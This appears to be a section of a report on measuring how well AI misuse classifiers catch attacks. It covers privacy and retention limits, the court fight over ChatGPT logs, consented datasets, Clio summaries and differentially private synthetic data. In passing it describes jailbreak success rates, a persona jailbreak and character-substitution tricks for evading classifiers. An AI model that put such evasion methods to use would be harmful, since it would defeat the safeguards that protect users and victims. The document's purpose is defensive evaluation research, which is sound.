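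Two other tests come closer to measuring recall, though not on live traffic. In 2025, Anthropic's automated jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against an unguarded Claude model and 4.4% of the time with classifiers in place, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. In the newer study, Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose attacks they had never used for training, and about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. If 1.4% is a share of all attempts, recall depends on how many of them drew a harmful answer. If a tenth did, the probe missed 14% of those.

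The final system's two stages could help Anthropic estimate recall on live traffic. The probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, which clears nearly all of them. Out of every million exchanges, 500 are flagged, about 54,500 are cleared by the second stage, and 945,000 are checked only by the probe. Staff could look for missed attacks by reading random samples from both unflagged groups. The paper's main results include no such estimate, which would take a lot of reading because attacks are so rare. Even if all 500 flagged exchanges were attacks and none of the 54,500 cleared ones were, staff would have to read about 51,000 of the other 945,000 without finding an attack to show that recall was at least 90%.

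## Privacy and legal limits on collecting attacks

To estimate a classifier's recall on live traffic, someone has to read conversations that it did not flag, nearly all of which belong to harmless users. Piet and colleagues write that testing on providers' traffic would be the most accurate method but is "not feasible in practice due to data privacy restrictions". Providers do run such tests on their own traffic, so the restriction mainly affects outsiders.

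Privacy rules, deletion schedules, commercial secrecy and criminal law each remove some of the data, and the removed data probably differs from what remains.

### Personal data inside prompts

In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) says people use ChatGPT to write intimate letters to a partner, ask about their immigration status, manage their money and do investigative journalism. Removing names and phone numbers from such conversations doesn't stop them being private.

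*Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of personal disclosures in WildChat, found identifying information in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. People paste in the documents they are working on, including other people's emails. Many conversations also mentioned sexual preferences or drug use, which software that searches for names and addresses will not detect.

Attacks may also contain the victim's personal data. If a user asks a chatbot for a message to frighten a named neighbour, the neighbour has the strongest interest in keeping the text private but never agreed to the chatbot's terms of service. Deleting the name and address protects the neighbour but can also remove the evidence that the threat was aimed at a real person. A classifier might then reasonably treat the request as fiction, which the test would count as a miss.

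### Consent, purpose and the GDPR

A user who lets a company store a conversation in order to provide a service has not necessarily agreed to let a university study it. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person. Several of its articles affect collections of attacks:

- **Articles 5 and 6** require a lawful basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest, and forbid reuse for an incompatible purpose. Scientific research with suitable safeguards counts as compatible.
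- **Article 5** also forbids keeping data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires, with more time allowed for research.
- **Article 9** sets extra conditions for data about health, sex life, religion and political opinions, all of which people discuss with chatbots.
- **Article 10** restricts data about criminal offences. A log that links people to attempted crimes may fall under it.
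- **Article 17** lets people have their data erased in many circumstances, with an exception where erasure would seriously impair research.

These rules allow some research, so "not feasible" reflects the providers' position more than the law. A provider that shares logs has to justify the decision and bears much of the risk if the safeguards fail, while outsiders get most of the benefit.

Anonymous data falls outside the GDPR, but free text is hard to anonymise. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data with the identifiers replaced might not count as personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The ruling could help researchers who receive redacted logs, though a long conversation about someone's job, illness and home town may identify them without a name. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR, including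 its definition of personal data.

The US has no general federal privacy law, so a company's own privacy promises matter more there. The Federal Trade Commission can treat breaking one as deception.

### How long the text exists

Providers keep some conversations longer than others. The table gives retention terms that Anthropic and Google published in 2025 and a retention period that OpenAI's lawyers described in court in May 2026.

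| Material | How long the provider keeps it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT conversations marked for deletion | 30 days |
| Claude consumer chats, if the user allows training | Up to 5 years |
| Claude consumer chats that the user deletes, without training | Up to 30 days |
| Claude chats flagged as policy violations | Up to 2 years, and classifier scores up to 7 |
| Gemini consumer chats | 18 months by default |
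| Gemini chats that human reviewers have read | Up to 3 years |

Anthropic keeps flagged chats longer than others, which makes sense for enforcement because staff need a record of repeated abuse. As a result, attacks that a classifier missed can be deleted before the ones it caught. A year later, an auditor could still check the classifier's precision, but many of the conversations needed to estimate its recall might be gone. If analysts discovered a new way of disguising attacks after three months, they could not fully reconstruct how often it had already got past the classifier.

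Users also affect which chats remain available. Someone attempting something forbidden has more reason than most people to delete the conversation or use a temporary chat, so a sample of the remaining chats may underrepresent attacks.

Business customers are harder still to study. Some have contracts under which the provider stores none of their prompts or answers after processing them. The News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of news organisations suing OpenAI, allege in a motion that the company destroyed nearly all logs from its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. They also report that OpenAI denied having control over the logs of its enterprise version of ChatGPT. A provider's own records may therefore lack attacks on products that other companies build with its model.

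### Secrecy, illegal material and help for attackers

Companies have commercial reasons to withhold attacks even where privacy law would let them share. A list of the attacks a classifier missed shows customers its weaknesses and attackers how to evade it. Shared logs may also lack documentation. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI told them in 2025 that it had no document explaining every field in its conversation logs and no document about the classifiers. An outsider who received those logs might not know which classifier had produced a label, or at what threshold.

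Possessing some material is a crime. US federal law prohibits the possession of child sexual abuse images and has no general exception for research. Companies that find such images must report them to a national clearing house and, since 2024, preserve what they report for a year. Outside researchers still can't obtain copies to test a classifier. British law makes it an offence to hold information likely to be useful to a terrorist, but academic research counts as a reasonable excuse.

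Attackers can copy published attacks or use them to look for gaps in a classifier trained on the same data. When Lin and colleagues released ToxicChat, they acknowledged the second risk but judged that the need for better detectors outweighed it, and they planned a request form to control access. Piet and colleagues defended their release partly by arguing that their jailbreaks were already public. That is a good reason to publish those jailbreaks, but if everyone released only attacks that were already public, public test sets would contain only attacks that defenders had already had a chance to study.

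### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and other news organisations brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs to measure how often it reproduced their work. The dispute is about copyright rather than misuse, but a court has had to weigh users' privacy against an outsider's need to read their conversations.

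On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete. The order was meant to help establish whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). Anyone measuring a misuse classifier would also want to know whether deleted chats contain a disproportionate share of attacks.

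The order applied even to chats that users had deleted, and OpenAI fought it. News Plaintiffs and OpenAI's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new data as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep most of the data it had already preserved, but its *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that this data no longer included conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. The exclusion protects European users but makes the preserved data a poor source for studying attacks in most European languages.

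The parties also negotiated over a sample. The news organisations proposed 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025, later asked the court for 120 million, and eventually accepted 20 million. In October, OpenAI offered to search those 20 million and hand over only the conversations related to the plaintiffs' work. The plaintiffs estimated that these made up 0.001% to 0.006% of all conversations, which would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

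For the rest, OpenAI proposed that the parties use metadata, such as classifier labels, instead of the text. This would reveal much less about users, but it would make a recall test impossible, because checking whether a classifier's labels are right requires the text.

#### The case for withholding the logs

OpenAI called the planned disclosure one of the largest transfers of private information a US district court had ever ordered. The users had no part in the lawsuit and no opportunity to object. OpenAI's software removed identifiers, but the company had not designed it to remove other private information. The court had refused to make the Times hand over its employees' chat logs, and OpenAI argued that people outside the case should not get less protection than a party to it.

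Safety research has a more public purpose than a copyright claim, but most of these objections apply to it too. Almost everyone whose conversation a researcher reads will have done nothing wrong. Holding data outside the company creates another copy that someone can steal or misuse, and the people in it can't take it back. If users expect strangers to read their chats, some will stop asking about an illness or an abusive partner. Knowing that the reader is looking for criminals may not reassure them.

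#### Why the court ordered disclosure

Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations in November 2025, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes three safeguards that the court found sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and an order restricting how the parties could use the material. Stein also found that users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose calls the government had secretly recorded, because the users had voluntarily given OpenAI their conversations.

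OpenAI's offer to run the search itself did not persuade the court. Data Privacy and Security Insider points out that when one side controls the search tools, the other can't check whether the results are complete. Outside evaluators have the same reason to want the text of a company's logs. If the company searches them itself for missed attacks, it will find the kinds it knows how to search for, and nobody else can tell how many remain.

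Evaluators can also appeal to the interests of people outside the conversation. A missed attack may lead to fraud or harassment, and its victims gain nothing from the attacker's privacy. Harmless users also benefit from accurate classifiers, because a false alarm may cause staff to read their conversation or suspend their account.

#### What happened to the sample

OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025. An AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions in it, or roughly 1,000 per conversation, and Judge Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less heavily redacted version on 22 January 2026, a week before the parties' deadline for gathering facts. The News Plaintiffs say this version still hid names and web domains they needed for their searches.

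They also say that OpenAI replaced more than a million of the chosen conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. Their expert concluded that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had retrieved web pages. A test of prompt injection detectors could also end up with too few of these conversations, which are the ones where an injection on a web page could reach the model. Replacing lost conversations with random ones restores the sample's size but doesn't correct the bias if some kinds of conversation are more likely to be lost.

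OpenAI had already stripped identifying details from other conversations. According to the plaintiffs, it had assembled 78 million of these by June 2023 to study how often ChatGPT repeated copyrighted text. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Judge Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million more logs. In May, OpenAI said that the plaintiffs had been able to inspect the set of 78 million for over a year.

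The plaintiffs asked for sanctions in July 2026, accusing OpenAI of hiding its ability to search the logs and of deleting evidence. OpenAI replied that the plaintiffs were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The court had apparently not ruled on the motion by late 2026. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reported on 2 November that the main question, whether training on the articles was fair use, was also undecided.

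OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it complied with the order and gave access under controls intended to prevent the copying of irrelevant conversations. Safety researchers have gained no access from the case. It may have made their position worse, because a court can demand only logs that exist, which gives companies a reason to keep fewer.

### Conversations released with users' knowledge

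Researchers can avoid much of this conflict by telling users in advance that they may publish the conversations. The Vicuna demo that supplied ToxicChat's queries was anonymous, and its notice reserved the right to distribute users' dialogue under a licence that allows anyone to reuse it. Lin and colleagues also got permission from the Vicuna team. They labelled the queries themselves rather than hire crowdworkers, because the text might contain personal details.

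Lin and colleagues replaced email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses with placeholders and manually removed any other personal information they could identify. Testing the commercial detectors still meant sending users' queries to the companies that ran them. Lin and colleagues considered this harmless, and the demo's notice supported that view, but a hospital or bank could not assume that sending out its own logs would be harmless.

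Two larger collections use similar arrangements:

| Collection | Source | Conversations | Privacy measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M (2023) | Vicuna demo and Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots | 1 million, with 25 models | Notice in the terms of use, names replaced, licence forbidding attempts to identify users |
| WildChat (2024) | Free access to ChatGPT for people who agreed to share their chats | 1 million | Explicit consent, automatic removal of personal details, IP addresses converted to codes |

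The LMSYS-Chat-1M licence also lets the publishers ask recipients to delete their copies, but the publishers have no practical way to check that everyone does. WildChat's consent process was stricter than a notice in terms of use, but automatic removal missed some personal details, which *Trust No Bot* found in the dataset. Users' consent also doesn't cover the people they write about.

People who accept public logging may attempt misuse more often or less often than other users. Serious attackers can easily avoid a site that announces it will publish everything, but the WildChat researchers suggest that a service without accounts may attract people who want to say things they would avoid saying on a site that requires registration. At least one of two automatic detectors flagged more than 10% of the user messages in WildChat as toxic. The collection could therefore have too many crude attacks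 and too few careful ones, which would tend to make a classifier's recall look better than it is.

Removing personal data can also change the attacks. LMSYS-Chat-1M replaces names with placeholders such as "NAME_1", and the redaction software can't always tell a user's name from a character's. One jailbreak in ToxicChat tells the chatbot to be Stephen King and swear freely. If the name were removed, a classifier would have one less clue that the prompt is a jailbreak. A classifier trained on redacted text might also learn to rely on the placeholders, which wouldn't appear in the messages it checks once deployed.

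Cleaning data for reasons other than privacy can do more damage. Lin and colleagues removed non-ASCII characters from ToxicChat because they considered them uninformative. These characters include the lookalike Cyrillic letters and invisible characters that Unit 42 found in a scam advertisement. If a ToxicChat user had disguised a query this way, it would either be missing from the published dataset or be easier to detect there than in its original form.

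Running a classifier on the original and redacted versions of the same attacks would measure how redaction affects its recall. Only someone with the originals can do that, but the publishers of a dataset could report the difference without releasing any private text.

### Clio and the limits of summaries

A provider can also publish summaries of its traffic instead of conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Anthropic's system for this in *Clio*. It works in five steps:

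1. A language model extracts features of each conversation, such as its language and a short description of what the user wanted, with instructions to leave out private details.
2. The system converts the descriptions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then groups similar ones.
3. Another model writes a title and summary for each group, again without private details. The system drops groups that contain too few conversations or too few different accounts.
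4. A model arranges the groups into broader categories that analysts can browse.
5. A final check removes any group whose summary might still identify someone.

In a test on about 19,500 artificial conversations, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Clio's privacy protection depends on models following instructions and on minimum group sizes, so it has no mathematical guarantee.

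Clio has revealed errors in Anthropic's misuse classifiers. The classifiers sometimes missed harmful content when a user asked Claude to translate it. They also wrongly flagged job seekers' requests for help with their own CVs and combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons. For safety investigations, Anthropic lets a limited number of staff trace a group of conversations back to individual accounts and read the text.

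From a published summary such as "Users asked for translations of threats", outside developers can learn what to test, but they need the threats themselves to run a classifier on them. Nor can anyone score a later classifier on the summary, so each figure applies only to the system that the provider tested at the time. The summary also leaves out any attack that only one person has discovered, because a group must reach a minimum size to appear.

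### Synthetic copies with differential privacy

Synthetic conversations would give outsiders text to run through a classifier. A developer trains a language model on private conversations, then has it write new ones with similar content. Without further protection, the model may repeat parts of the originals. Differential privacy reduces this risk by limiting how much any one person's data can affect the result.

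Let D and D′ be two sets of conversations that differ only in whether they include one particular user. A random process M, which here covers both training the model and generating text, is differentially private if

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every such pair and every set of possible results S. Small values of ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) mean strong privacy, because the result would be almost as likely without that user. Developers usually achieve this by limiting how far each person's data can change the model during training and adding random noise to the changes.

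The same guarantee makes rare attacks unlikely to appear in the synthetic text. Suppose that ε is 1, δ is 0, and a new trick would have a one-in-a-million chance of appearing if nobody in the private data had used it. If one person has used it, the chance is at most e times as high, or about 2.7 in a million. If ten people have used it, the chance can be up to e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as high, or about 2.2%. For a jailbreak with hundreds of users, the limit has no practical effect.

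A synthetic copy can therefore preserve popular jailbreaks but must leave out a trick that only one attacker knows. A classifier is least likely to have learned such tricks, so its recall will probably be higher on the synthetic copy than on the real attacks. No adjustment can fix this while keeping the privacy guarantee, because a copy that reliably reproduced one person's attack would reveal that that person's data was in the original set.

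There seem to be few or no published tests of misuse classifiers trained or scored on synthetic text of this kind. A provider could run one by training one copy of a classifier on real conversations and another on synthetic conversations from the same month, then testing both on real conversations from the next month. It should report recall separately for attacks that many people used and attacks that only one person used, since an average could hide lower recall on the second group. The synthetic attacks would be machine-written, like those in WildJailbreak, so a good score on them would still need checking against real attacks.

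*Urania* (2025), by researchers at Google, describes a system similar to Clio that protects its summaries with differential privacy. These summaries can't be used to score a classifier either.

### Sharing attacks between companies

Companies that can't publish attacks may still share them with one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. Confidential sharing reduces the risk of helping attackers but leaves academics and smaller developers without the data.

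Companies can share hashes of abusive images (short codes calculated from the files), which let other companies recognise a known image without holding a copy. Hashing works much less well for text, because an ordinary hash changes completely when one letter does, and an attacker can reword a jailbreak in seconds. A developer testing a classifier on another company's attacks also needs their actual wording, so sharing hashes doesn't avoid the privacy problem.

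Shared attacks have the same selection problem as incident reports, because somebody had to notice them. But a company that tests its classifier on a competitor's attacks is at least not limited to those its own systems caught.

### Tests inside the company

The remaining option is for outsiders to examine the conversations on the provider's premises and take away only the results. Estimating recall requires only a few counts, none of which reveals anything about a particular user.

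Stripping identifying details from the roughly 50,000 conversations needed to demonstrate very high recall would take an hour or two, based on an OpenAI engineer's 2025 estimate that the company's software would need three to four weeks to process 20 million. Reading the conversations would take far longer, and the readers would still see private material, so users' privacy would depend on who the readers were and what they had promised.

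The copyright case shows how such an arrangement can go wrong. OpenAI let the plaintiffs inspect its training data on company laptops in a single room in San Francisco. The News Plaintiffs say they had nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and that OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down searches in progress. In November 2024, they reported that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI says that the plaintiffs had requested the change that caused this, that it affected only a temporary drive, and that no data was lost.

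Evaluators invited by a company should get more cooperation than opponents in a lawsuit, but they depend on that cooperation just as much, because the company supplies the computers and knows which records are missing. To trust a recall figure, outsiders would need to draw the random sample themselves from a complete list of conversations, including those whose text the company no longer has. They would also need to keep their own record of the labels and be free to publish a bad result.

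Even a well-run test of this kind produces a score for only one classifier in one period. Other researchers can't check the labels or try a different classifier unless the company keeps the labelled sample and lets them run their software on it. Keeping the sample would mean storing users' conversations for longer than the service requires, which the privacy rules limit.
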